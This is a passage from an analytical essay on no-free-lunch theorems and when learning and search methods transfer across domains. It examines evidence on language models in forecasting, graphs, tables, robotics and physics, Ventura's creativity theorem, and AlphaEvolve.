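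Ebtekar and colleagues respond by treating every language available to the learner as part of its vantage point. If a more suitable language is available, a short program can find and use it. This makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but it also means there is no single universal learner. How well a learner starts in a new domain depends on what its background information contains about that domain.

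### Why nobody can run the ideal learner

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string or the exact weights of the Solomonoff prior. A 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which Sterkenburg adapts, shows that no program can eventually learn to predict every computable sequence, however it is designed. Suppose such a predictor existed. A second program could run the predictor at each step, find an outcome to which it gives a probability of at most one half, and make that the next outcome. The resulting sequence is computable because a program generates it, but the predictor never learns it.

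Every learner that runs on a computer fails on some computable sequence, and the program for that sequence is only slightly longer than the learner's code. So at best, only an ideal learner that prefers short descriptions does well on all problems that have them.

*Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) treats uncomputability as a virtue, arguing that a complete method of induction has to be uncomputable. Lattimore and Hutter suggest using ordinary compression programs as approximations, and Ebtekar and colleagues present universal induction as a standard for judging real systems. These are good reasons to study universal induction, but they don't show that any particular approximation works across domains. The evidence for that has to come from experiments like those of Goldblum and colleagues. Putnam's sequence is not much of a problem in practice, since it is designed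 to defeat one predictor and is unlikely to come up unless an opponent is choosing the data.

### Learning the prior from past problems

Perhaps we can learn a prior instead of assuming one. In meta-learning, a system uses its results on earlier problems to choose or adjust the learner for the next one. According to Goldblum and colleagues, Giraud-Carrier and Provost argued in 2005 that meta-learning avoids Wolpert's conclusion under minimal assumptions, as long as data sets share enough structure for the choice of learner to generalise.

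Goldblum and colleagues add that choosing among many learners need not lead to overfitting. For 100 million candidate models and 20,000 validation examples, they calculate a probability above 99 per cent that the chosen model's test error is within 3.4 percentage points of its validation error. (Their formula gives 2.4 points.) As with any held-out test, this holds only within one domain.

But a record on past problems is only more training data, as Wolpert's example of Professors Smith and Jones showed, so the same theorem applies. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version for series of problems. Suppose each kitchen has its own labels for the eight kinds of oatmeal, which gives 256 possible labelings per kitchen, and the eater has found the same labels in nine kitchens. Among all possible series of ten kitchens that begin with those nine, each of the 256 labelings is equally common in the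 tenth.

They apply the same reasoning to evolution. In their example, each creature in a population computes some function on the numbers 0 to 18, and only those that give the right answer each day survive. If every possible function is equally common at the start, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth, so only one in 19 survives it. Natural selection can strengthen a useful bias but cannot produce one from a uniform starting population.

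Meta-learning therefore replaces an assumption about the next example with one about the next problem. This can still be an improvement, because the assumption that the next data set will resemble the last hundred is easier to examine than an unstated prior. One can set aside some of the hundred and see whether experience with the others helps with those.

### Meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz claims more for a related strategy, meta-induction. A meta-inductive predictor combines the forecasts of all the methods available to it and gives more weight to those that have done well so far. Over a long run, it does nearly as well as the best of them, whatever the sequence of events. Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, describes Wolpert's theorem as a radical version of Hume's scepticism and discusses its apparent conflict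 with his own results.

Suppose one method always gives the next bowl a 90 per cent chance of being bad, and another always gives it a 90 per cent chance of being tasty. The eater mixes them, starting with equal weights. After 100 bad bowls, the first method has lost about 15 bits and the second 332. By Sterkenburg's bound, the mixture has lost at most one bit more than the better of the two. The same would be true if all 100 bowls had been tasty.

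Wolpert replies that this is one of several known free lunches, which depend on correlations between the algorithms' errors, and he doesn't accept it as a solution to Hume's problem. He also accuses Schurz of favouring a prior that is uniform over frequencies, such as the share of tasty bowls, instead of over individual sequences. He says that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict that prior. Schurz answers in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023) that his account is not tied to any particular prior. He is right about this, since the one-bit bound holds for every sequence.

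The bound doesn't contradict Wolpert's theorem either, because it compares the mixture only with the methods it combines. Meta-induction thus avoids assuming a prior by settling for a weaker guarantee. It needs regular feedback and a good method among those it combines.

The mixture can also predict badly when the domain changes. Suppose that after 100 bad bowls, the eater moves to a kitchen where every bowl is tasty. The mixture now gives the pessimistic method 9¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the optimistic one, and it takes 100 tasty bowls to make the weights equal again. Over those bowls the mixture loses about 331 bits, while giving even odds each time would lose 100. This is negative transfer, yet the guarantee still holds, because each method did equally badly in one of the two kitchens. The eater could avoid the loss by resetting the weights when changing kitchens, but would need some reason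 to think that the new kitchen was different.

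## When a method transfers from one domain to another

The eater's experience only did harm in the second kitchen, but many transfers between domains go better. The outcome depends on what the method relies on and whether the new domain has it. Researchers have measured both for a few kinds of data.

### Advantage over what

A method transfers if its advantage over a stated baseline in one domain also holds in another. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether a method succeeds because it suits the new domain or because every method works there. The table gives the probability of finding a 1 within two tries in five small domains, all made from the eight functions of the earlier example. Within each domain, every function is equally likely.

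| Functions in the domain | Order c-b-a | Order a-b-c | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores never decrease from a to c | 3/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Scores never increase from a to c | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Exactly one 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| At least two 1s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

Suppose someone has tested c-b-a only on the never-decreasing functions, where it succeeds on three of the four. If they then try it on functions with at least two 1s, it succeeds every time, but so does every other order, so its advantage has not transferred. On the never-increasing functions, c-b-a succeeds on only two of the four, while a-b-c succeeds on three. There, c-b-a does 17 percentage points worse than random search, whereas it did 8 points better on the never-decreasing functions.

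In the last row, one function rises from a to c and the other falls, so the rule "scores never decrease" is false there, but c-b-a does better than in any earlier row. Its success doesn't depend on that rule. Because c-b-a checks point a last, the only 1 it can miss is a lone 1 at point a. It therefore beats random search exactly when a lone 1 is at point a less than a third of the time. The never-decreasing functions meet this condition, and so do many domains that look nothing like them.

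### Two bad inferences and a better one

The argument that a method will work in a new domain because it worked in an old one is missing a premise. Success on the never-decreasing functions is compatible with any of the other four rows. The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that a lone 1 is seldom at *a* in the new domain, and we can check that premise on a sample of problems.

A method that works in one domain can also work in another without violating the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem fixes the total of a method's gains and losses over all functions, but not which functions the losses fall on. Suppose a search rule beats random search by 30 percentage points on a billion of the baker's 95 trillion functions. It must then lose by an average of about 0.0003 points on the rest. The rule could also win by 30 points on a second domain of a billion other functions. The theorem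 would then require an average loss of about 0.0006 points on the remaining functions.

A method's advantage carries over to the extent that the new domain has the structure the method exploits. Suppose a share r of the new problems are never-decreasing functions and the rest are never-increasing. The advantage of c-b-a over random search is then r/12 − (1 − r)/6, by the inner-product formula. If nine problems in ten are never-decreasing, c-b-a keeps 5.8 of its 8.3 points. If only two in three are, it performs the same as random search.

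The claim that a method transfers if the new domain has the structure it exploits can easily become empty. If we identify that structure only by seeing where the method succeeds, every success will confirm that the structure was present. To make a prediction, we have to name the structure beforehand and test for it separately. We can deliberately destroy the structure, or remove the part of the method that supposedly exploits it, and see whether the advantage disappears.

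### Transfer or coverage

Transfer is also harder to identify with general-purpose models, which are single trained models that people use for many kinds of task. A large language model is trained on so much text that its training data may already cover a domain that is new to the user. If the eater's classifier had already been trained on bowls from the second kitchen, its good results there would come from that training and not from transfer.

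The difference between coverage and transfer doesn't matter to someone who only wants predictions for the second kitchen, but it matters to someone considering a third, because coverage gives no reason for confidence about places that the training data left out. A model can also rely on both at once. Its training data may include the technique that solves a problem but not the problem itself, so the technique is covered and the model has to transfer it to the problem.

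### A review of 186 papers

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), the broadest recent survey of the question, examines whether language models can replace architectures designed for one kind of data. It covers 186 papers about nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series and molecules. A specialised architecture has an assumption about its data built in. A graph network, for instance, gives the same answer regardless of the order in which the points are listed, whereas a standard language model reads them in sequence and may answer differently if the order changes.

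Rezaee finds no evidence that language models have replaced such architectures in general. Language models do well in some conditions, such as when only a handful of labelled examples are available. But many successful systems still have a specialised part, which has moved elsewhere, for example into a separate encoder or a tool that the language model calls. MLE-STAR, which won medals in 64 per cent of the Kaggle data-science competitions in its evaluation, uses such tools. Its language model chooses and refines the pipeline, while conventional machine-learning models make the predictions.

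The review cites the no-free-lunch theorem to explain why built-in assumptions are unavoidable. But a suitable bias can come from training data as well as from the architecture, and Rezaee acknowledges that language models have biases too. So we can't use the theorem to predict that a general architecture will perform worse than a specialized one.

One person selected and screened all the papers. By Rezaee's own checks, the search missed about one relevant paper in seven, and agreement with an independent rater was moderate (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). About 40 per cent of the papers are preprints, and some of the central ones tested models that are now several generations old. The primary studies are worth examining closely rather than just tallying their verdicts, particularly since the review misdescribes a result in one of the most important.

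### Forecasting without the language model

That study concerns time-series forecasting, which means predicting future values of a series such as hourly electricity use. Several groups had built forecasters around pretrained language models, hoping that skill with sequences of words would carry over to sequences of numbers. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) removed the language model from three of these forecasters. One simplified version used only the remaining parts. Two others replaced the language model with a single small network layer trained from scratch.

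This is the right baseline because a forecaster might beat all its competitors through the way it splits and rescales the numbers, and that would not be evidence about language.

On 13 data sets and two measures of error, at least one of three simplified versions without the language model beat the original forecaster in 26 of 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 of 26 for CALF and 19 of 26 for OneFitsAll. These counts make the language models look worse than they were, because each original was compared with three alternatives. If all four versions were equally good, the original would come first about a quarter of the time and lose 19 or 20 comparisons. OneFitsAll's result is what we would expect if its language model made no difference. Even for Time-LLM, removing the language model without replacing it lowered the error in 16 comparisons, raised it in nine and left it unchanged in one.

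Time-LLM has 6.6 billion parameters and took 3,003 minutes to train on a set of weather records, while the simplified versions averaged about 245,000 parameters and two minutes. Since the language model did not improve results on average, the extra size and training time are hard to justify.

Tan and colleagues also found that shuffling the whole input series raised the error by between 50 and 118 per cent on the two data sets they report. The increase was broadly similar with and without the language model. So these forecasters do use temporal order, but they don't need the language model to do it. Rezaee writes that shuffling barely changed the predictions, which these results contradict.

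In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) reply that such tests are too small and stay too close to the training data. They trained forecasters built on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on 55 data sets together, then tested the forecasters on new stretches of ten data sets they had trained on and on seven they had not.

In the version that kept GPT-2's weights fixed, the forecaster with the language model beat the one without it on six of the ten familiar data sets and six of the seven new ones. The largest gain was on the new NASDAQ data, where the language model cut the mean squared error from 1.854 to 0.735. On the other five data sets, it raised the error by 2 to 8 per cent.

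The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. They share several data sets, and Qiu and colleagues also got lower errors without the language model on some of them, such as traffic and electricity use. The new evidence is mostly about unfamiliar series. GPT-2 learned from web pages and probably did not memorise the unseen data sets, so coverage does not obviously explain the results.

Qiu and colleagues also found that pretraining helped most on series whose statistical properties drift over time. When they used a trained switch to choose which pieces of a series went through the language model, it sent 84 per cent of an unseen air-quality data set through the model but only 14 per cent of the electricity data. They found the link with drift in results they already had, which would normally be a weakness, but it reappeared in artificial series whose drift they controlled. Someone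 with a new series could therefore measure its drift before deciding whether a language model is worth using.

It is less clear what carries over from text. The language model also received a written description of each data set, which a forecaster without a language model cannot use. Forecasts were worse without the description, especially for unseen data, so some of the advantage may come from the extra information. Qwen-3, a stronger language model, did not consistently improve on GPT-2. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey from August 2026, describes the evidence as mixed. It explains that a test compares two different systems if it removes the language model but also changes the encoder, the preprocessing or the tuning budget.

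### Graphs in words and tables from memory

A language model can also answer questions about a graph, a network of points and links, if someone first describes it in words. Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023), in *Talk like a Graph*, put the same graphs and questions to PaLM 62B, a Google model, in nine wordings. When asked to list the points linked to a given point, the model was right 53.8 per cent of the time if the description grouped the links by point, 19.8 per cent if it listed them as pairs, and 4.0 per cent if it presented them as friendships between people. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst wordings ranged from 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task and the style of prompt.

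Rewording the description of a graph doesn't change the graph, so the model was using the layout of the text at least as much as the structure of the network. A user who found that it worked on graphs with one wording couldn't rely on it with another. Without examples in the prompt, PaLM judged whether two points were linked with an average accuracy of 44.5 per cent, while always answering "no" would have scored 54 per cent.

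PaLM 62B is an old model, so its scores can't be used to judge what current models can do. The test design is still useful because it changes only something that should make no difference. According to Rezaee, a companion study from the same group replaced the text with a trained graph encoder and gained up to 73 points, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from putting graphs into words.

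When a language model does well on tables, the main worry is that it has seen them before. Rezaee reports that audits found contamination in four of eight widely used tabular benchmarks, and that Bordt and colleagues could not separate some apparently strong results from memorisation. A language model called Tabula-8B had seemed to beat XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, by 5 to 15 points, but a later study found test data in Tabula-8B's training data. In the same study, the underlying model reached 92.2 per cent of Tabula-8B's average accuracy after general instruction training with no tables, so most of that accuracy did not depend on training on tables.

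A comparison can also be unfair because one method has more information. SimKGC, a text-based system that fills gaps in databases of facts, outperformed methods that use only the pattern of links, but it also used descriptions of the people and places involved. Its advantage should carry over to other databases with good descriptions, and there is no reason to expect it in databases without any.

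### TabPFN

Memorisation can't explain TabPFN's results, because its developers trained it on synthetic tables. It has no language component. It takes in a whole table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows without further training, so the trained model itself works as a learning algorithm. Its inductive bias comes from the synthetic tables rather than from an architecture designed around real ones.

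According to Rezaee, TabPFN beat tree-based methods on small data sets and matched systems that automatically tune a range of methods, at a reported 230 times their speed. Later versions handle up to 10,000 rows. Other researchers have extended the approach to time series, with light work to turn each series into a suitable table, and to graphs, by adding columns that summarise each point's neighbours. On some graph problems, it competes with well-tuned graph networks.

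This is probably the best evidence in the review that a single learned bias can serve several kinds of data. However, when people add columns about a point's neighbours, they supply the assumption that linked points carry information about each other, and TabPFN learns only what that information is.

TabPFN's advantage also has limits within tabular data. In evaluations across 142 data sets, models of this type were strongest on small and medium-sized tables whose training and test rows came from the same distribution. When the test rows came from a later period, or from groups missing from the training data, tree-based and other methods did as well or better. TabPFN's advantage thus seems to transfer more easily to a new subject than to test data that differ in these ways.

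Goldblum and colleagues point to a longer trend in the same direction. Neural networks replaced hand-designed methods for images and text, and transformers now perform tasks that each used to have their own type of system. This history is good evidence that an architecture and its training method can transfer. It is weaker evidence that trained models can, because for most of the period engineers trained a new network for every task.

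### Language models and robots

The general-purpose models of 2026 use the same trained weights for every task, including, surprisingly, controlling robots. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 for operating computers, including for 3D modelling. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that an employee then connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and after five rounds it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

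A more systematic test is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details.

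GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. Every model walked to its goal in every navigation episode. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

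These figures compare language models only with one another, so they don't show an advantage over methods designed for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) does make that comparison. In its index of robot-control benchmarks, language models held the top two places in November 2026, ahead of every dedicated robot controller. Playground sells robot evaluations, but the change it reports is large. The leading system's relative capability rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year.

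新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, describes an October 2026 test in which four language models controlled simulated robots through the same software. They beat specialised controllers at following instructions and at spatial understanding. On general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring, all four lost to a specialised controller called Paimon. In one episode, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint to hold the pot by its handles, the model lifted it properly with both hands.

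The conditional would lead us to expect this division. Following an instruction for a robot has a lot in common with following one on a computer, and locating an object has a lot in common with 3D modelling. Text and images contain much less information about how a pot feels when the grip is wrong. But the gap may already be closing. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), another Chinese report, covers trials with real two-armed robots in which GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent of attempts across 16 tasks, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

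These results could reflect a method transferring or training data that cover robots. Because Artificial Analysis's test used new scenes, the models couldn't simply recall a solution and had to work out from practice what their code would do. But that shows transfer from five scenes to ten similar ones, not how much the models had already learned about robots, simulators and control code. The absence of robots from OpenAI's launch material isn't good evidence that the training data lacked them, since the company has robotics staff. Either better general reasoning or more robot data could explain a doubling of scores in two months.

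Some of a model's success with robots may also come from other software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that success depends heavily on how a model connects to the robot. Models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or used simple tools for orientation. When a model supervises a controller, the model decides what to do and the controller supplies the knowledge of how to move. The resulting score therefore measures the two together, and may not hold if the same model drives a robot without such a controller.

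### Language models and physics

Recall is easier to separate from transfer in physics calculations, because the text a model could have learned from is mostly public. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research problems with unpublished answers, collected from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for an average of under $3 each. Several answers that the team first marked wrong were correct, and the experts' own solutions contained the errors.

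Astra still solved 46 problems without web access. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from particular papers, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Such memorisation is plainly coverage, but a memorised formula was seldom the answer, because contributors often made a problem by changing something in a calculation they had already published. In one case, the published calculation was for a five-dimensional spacetime and the problem was to find the four-dimensional version. A solver had to adapt the equations, notice where they become singular, and write a program to solve them numerically.

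Access to the literature wasn't enough to transfer a method. All five agents in the study had the same web access, and the three weaker ones solved between 21 and 34 problems each. The two stronger agents evidently could apply a known technique to a new case. The new cases were close to existing results, though, because Chandra and colleagues chose problems that extend those results by known techniques and left out important open problems.

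Chandra and colleagues also doubt that the agents' skill at calculation extends to the rest of research. In their experience, agents asked to suggest new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, and they are poor at switching to an easier and equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. The researchers acknowledge that these are impressions, not measurements. If they are right, an agent's near-perfect calculation is a poor guide to how well it chooses what to calculate, even within one field.

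Another benchmark, *PHYRD* (2026), tests coverage of physics separately from the ability to transfer it. One track asks AI models to derive published results. The other changes a physical model, an assumption or a condition and tests whether the AI models notice which arguments no longer hold. An AI model that did well on the first track and badly on the second would have good coverage of physics but little ability to transfer it.

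### When earlier learning does harm

Measuring negative transfer requires comparing the same learner with and without its earlier experience. A forecaster that contains a language model and one that doesn't also differ in size and design, so comparing them is not quite enough. Qiu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with a version of their forecaster in which all of GPT-2's weights could change during training. They started one copy from the weights GPT-2 had learned from text and the other from random weights.

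The text-trained copy had a lower mean squared error on 12 of the 17 data sets, by up to 27 per cent, and a higher one on the other five, by 2 to 9 per cent. Two of those five were unseen data sets, so pretraining did not reliably help even under the conditions that favoured it most. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Tan and colleagues had found that pretraining helped CALF less when they trained and tested it on one data set at a time. Of four variants, the one that started from random weights and then trained on the series had the lowest error in eight cases, while the original, with its pretrained language model, had the lowest in three.

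Data from other domains can fail to help in the same way. In Qiu and colleagues' study, training on many data sets beat training on one in more than 70 per cent of the tests on familiar data, which is a good reason to pool data by default. In the remaining tests, a forecaster trained only on its own domain did at least as well.

The physics errors show more clearly than these averages how the harm comes about. On the four-dimensional problem, two of the weaker agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the five-dimensional paper and used its formulas unchanged. GLM also wrongly declared another problem equivalent to a different one. In each case the agent relied on a resemblance that was real but incomplete.

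A stronger agent, Claude Opus 5.5, made a similar mistake on a different problem. The question specified the initial data, but when Opus had web access, it used the initial data from a related paper instead and got the wrong answer. Without web access, it used the data in the question. Each agent attempted each problem only once under each condition, so these results don't show how often this happens.

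## Whether one creative method can serve every domain

Dan Ventura (2011) argues in *No Free Lunch in the Search for Creativity* that no creative method works in every domain. He treats creativity as a search for a novel and useful artefact, such as a painting or a melody, and proves that no search strategy is best until we know something about the task.

### Ventura's theorem

Ventura assumes a finite set D of possible artefacts. Exactly one is the target, and each is equally likely to be it. A strategy, which includes the creator's experience and background knowledge, tries one artefact after another, and Ventura counts it as more creative the sooner it finds the target. The theorem is that every strategy has probability n/|D| of finding the target within n tries.

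Suppose a client has one of 1,000 shades of grey in mind, and a designer has time to show 50 samples. The chance of showing the right one is 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent, whether the designer works from dark to light, chooses samples by taste or picks them at random.

To prove this, we count targets. The first sample is right for exactly one of the 1,000 possible targets. So is the second, if it is a new shade, and so on, so 50 samples cover 50 targets. In symbols, let P_a(j) be the probability that the strategy finds target a on exactly its jth try. Then

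Σ_a Σ_j P_a(j) × 1/|D| = (1/|D|) Σ_j Σ_a P_a(j) = n/|D|,

where j runs from 1 to n. The last step holds because, for each try, the probabilities P_a(j) add up to 1 over all the targets. (Ventura starts his sum at j = 0, which would count one try too many.)

The target is equally likely to turn up on any of the |D| tries, so the expected number of tries is (|D| + 1)/2, or 500.5 for the designer. Ventura gives |D|/2, which is slightly too low. The correct figure matches Igel and Toussaint's formula for one good candidate. The theorem is a special case of the results on closure under permutation, since moving the single target to another candidate gives another problem in the set.

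### What the proof assumes

As with Theorem 1, every try has to be new. A designer who picks 50 samples at random and forgets which ones the client has seen has a 4.9 per cent chance of success, and one who keeps showing the same shade has a 0.1 per cent chance.

Feedback from near misses makes a much bigger difference. Suppose the client in the example, who answers only yes or no, also says "too dark" or "too light". The designer can then show the middle shade, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on, and will always find the target within ten tries. The target is still equally likely to be any shade, but the proof fails because the second sample now depends on the target. It is darker for some targets and lighter for others, so the second try is right for two targets instead of one, and the tenth is right for 489.

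Ventura also gives a version with graded scores, which again comes to n/|D|. By Streeter's condition, this can hold in general only if the scores so far give no information about which untried artefact is better. In most creative work, they do. If a poem nearly works, a version with one word changed is more likely to work than a random string of words.

The theorem also assumes that every artefact is equally likely to be the target. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the target is among 100 particular shades. A designer who knows this and shows 50 of them succeeds with probability 25 per cent, while one who shows 50 of the other shades succeeds with probability 2.8 per cent. Ventura agrees that the ideal strategy would try the most probable artefact first, but he points out that nobody knows these probabilities for an interesting domain. He also averages over all possible distributions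 and gets n/|D| again, but this averaging only restores the uniform distribution, as Wolpert and Macready's average over priors does.

Finally, Ventura considers several acceptable targets. If there are k of them, he shows that the average chance of success is at most kn/|D|, and he remarks that this doesn't depend on the strategy. But two strategies can have the same upper bound and still perform very differently. Suppose there are 1,000 colours around a wheel and a client will accept any colour in a run of ten neighbours, which is equally likely to start anywhere. For 50 samples the bound is 50 per cent. A designer who shows every tenth colour reaches it, whereas one who shows 50 neighbouring colours succeeds with probability 5.9 per cent. Every colour is equally likely to be acceptable, but the first designer is more than eight times as likely to succeed because the acceptable colours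 are clustered. If they were scattered at random, all strategies would succeed with probability 40 per cent, but that would follow from the symmetry of the problem, not from Ventura's bound.

### Whether only some artefacts matter

The usual reply to a no-free-lunch theorem is that people care about only some of the problems it averages over. Ventura says machine learning researchers universally accept this reply. He finds it intuitively right for learning but is much less sure it works for creativity. The ultimate painting, if there were one, would differ from one time and place to another, and even the definition of a painting changes. So he doubts we can say which artefacts are likely targets, even within a single domain.

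His doubt doesn't justify the uniform premise. Nearly all arrangements of a million coloured pixels look like television static, and however much tastes have changed, people have never liked all arrangements equally. A strategy that avoids static therefore has an advantage in every period, although nobody could write down the probabilities.

The doubt applies more strongly to methods that learn the probabilities from past successes. Creative work has to be new, so once a work succeeds, repeating it or copying it closely no longer counts as a success. A painter who studies the admired paintings of the last century learns a lot about what people value, but also what no longer counts as original. A method that relies on resemblance to past successes can therefore lose some of its advantage in creative work even when the domain stays the same.

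### Searching for programs instead of artefacts

Thirteen years later, Ventura returned to the subject with Daniel Brown in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs* (2024). They measure how hard a creative search is by its density, the share of possible artefacts that are good. For example, of the 17,576 strings of three letters, 1,340 are words in the Scrabble dictionary, a density of 7.6 per cent. Ten strings typed at random have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one word.

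They count 765 essentially different positions in noughts and crosses, of which 94, or 12 per cent, are wins or draws for the first player. They mistakenly treat that 12 per cent as the chance that random play avoids defeat, even though most of the 765 positions are unfinished games. Those 94 make up 68 per cent of the 138 finished positions.

Ventura and Brown's main example is the Library of Babel, from a story by Jorge Luis Borges. The library contains every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page and 80 characters to a line. There are 29 possible characters, so the number of books has about 1.9 million digits. Ventura and Brown estimate the share of books that contain only English words, in any order, by treating every word as five letters long. About one five-letter string in 1,000 is a word, so the share is about 10⁻⁶⁰ for sentences of 20 words and about 10⁻⁶⁵⁵⁹⁸⁰ for books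 of 10,933 such sentences. They conclude that creativity can be a direct search for artefacts only in simple domains.

Density shows only how badly blind search performs. An author who writes one word at a time and crosses out the bad ones is also searching among books, but never comes across the nonsense. Ventura and Brown recognise that building books from words removes most of the nonsense, but they say that far too many books remain to list.

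Ventura and Brown propose searching for short programs that produce artefacts. Following work by Mondol and Brown, they call an object trivial if a short, fast program can produce it, like a million 1s, and random if only a long program can produce it quickly, like a record of coin tosses. The interesting objects are those whose only short programs take a long time to run. This measure is related to Kolmogorov complexity, and no program can calculate it in general. They think this search gives creativity a common basis across domains, which would differ only in what the programs do.

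This is a serious candidate for a single creative method, but a smaller space doesn't by itself make the search feasible. There are still up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than 1,000 bits, a number with 302 digits. If each is equally likely to be the right one, Ventura's theorem applies to the programs too. Ventura and Brown accept that the search would need a way to judge programs as well as artefacts, and that finding one may be hard.

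### Whether language modelling is a dead end

In the same paper, Ventura and Brown argue that language modelling is probably a creative dead end and will never itself produce creative output. They reason that the training text already exists, so by definition it isn't creative, and that training teaches a model to blend the examples it has seen. They say that reshuffling such material cannot produce results that are both novel and valuable.

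Mathematics is a good place to test this, because people can check whether a result is new and correct. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that does much of what Ventura and Brown recommend. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, a scoring function written for the problem rates the new versions, and the best become the starting points for the next round. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which improved on a method from 1969. It also found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, more than anyone had found before.

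Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. One was to find a small set of points in a finite space that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional construction was slightly smaller than the best known one, and other AI systems then proved that it worked and put the proof into a form a computer could check. Two of AlphaEvolve's constructions inspired further papers by Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians involved. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has since helped solve several of Paul Erdős's open problems and improved the known lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before some pattern is unavoidable.

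These results contradict the claim. The language model proposed the programs, the constructions were new, and mathematicians valued them enough to build on them. In their first reason, Ventura and Brown overlook that old ingredients can make a new product, as every book in the Library of Babel is made from the same 29 characters. In their second, they overlook selection. A proposal that a model makes only once in 10,000 attempts has an 86 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 20,000, and a good scoring function will pick it out.

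Ventura and Brown say only that language modelling will not produce creative output by itself, so they could reply that the scoring function did the creative part. This is a fair description of AlphaEvolve, but not a general defence of their claim. In Chandra and colleagues' physics tests, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the new problems without a scoring function to guide it. Human mathematicians also discard most of their ideas after checking them, and nobody concludes that only the checking was creative.

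AlphaEvolve gives more support to Ventura and Brown's positive proposal. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching among programs favours simple and regular objects, because many elegant constructions can be described in short code, while the many messy near-solutions can't. But this can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaEvolve also did well on problems whose best solutions have no simple description, and its programs often run to thousands of lines.

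Georgiev and colleagues judged in 2025 that AlphaEvolve excels at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new one. AlphaEvolve looks for examples and does not prove theorems, so their judgement doesn't show a limit of language models in general.

### One search method, many scoring functions

AlphaEvolve is also one of the best examples of a search method that works in many domains. In its first tests, on more than 50 open problems from several branches of mathematics, it matched the best known result in about 75 per cent and improved on it in 20 per cent. By 2026, Google DeepMind was reporting uses well outside mathematics. AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut one kind of error by 30 per cent. It helped a neural network find workable solutions to over 88 per cent of power-grid problems,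 up from 14 per cent, and it shortened a logistics company's routes by 10.4 per cent. Google DeepMind selected these successes, so they show that the method can work in many domains but not how often it does.

For each problem, someone has to give AlphaEvolve a description in ordinary language, a starting program and a scoring function that it cannot change. Needing a new scoring function doesn't make the method less general, because every search algorithm in Wolpert and Macready's theorem also faces a new objective function with each new problem. The method's generality depends on how much knowledge of the domain people put into these materials beyond stating what they want.

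AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles when nobody can find a smooth score for a problem, meaning one that changes gradually as a solution improves. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of cylinders that touch, but Georgiev and colleagues got better results, and got them faster, with a score based on the distances between the cylinders. Unlike the count, the distances show how close the cylinders are to touching.

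Hints also improved AlphaEvolve's results. Georgiev and colleagues asked it for small Nikodym sets in a plane of q² points. These sets are related to the sets with a line in every direction. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve removed only about q log q points from the full plane. When they told it that a set with about q^(3/2) fewer points was possible, it soon found sets close to that size and eventually matched it. It also did much better when the user was an expert in the problem.

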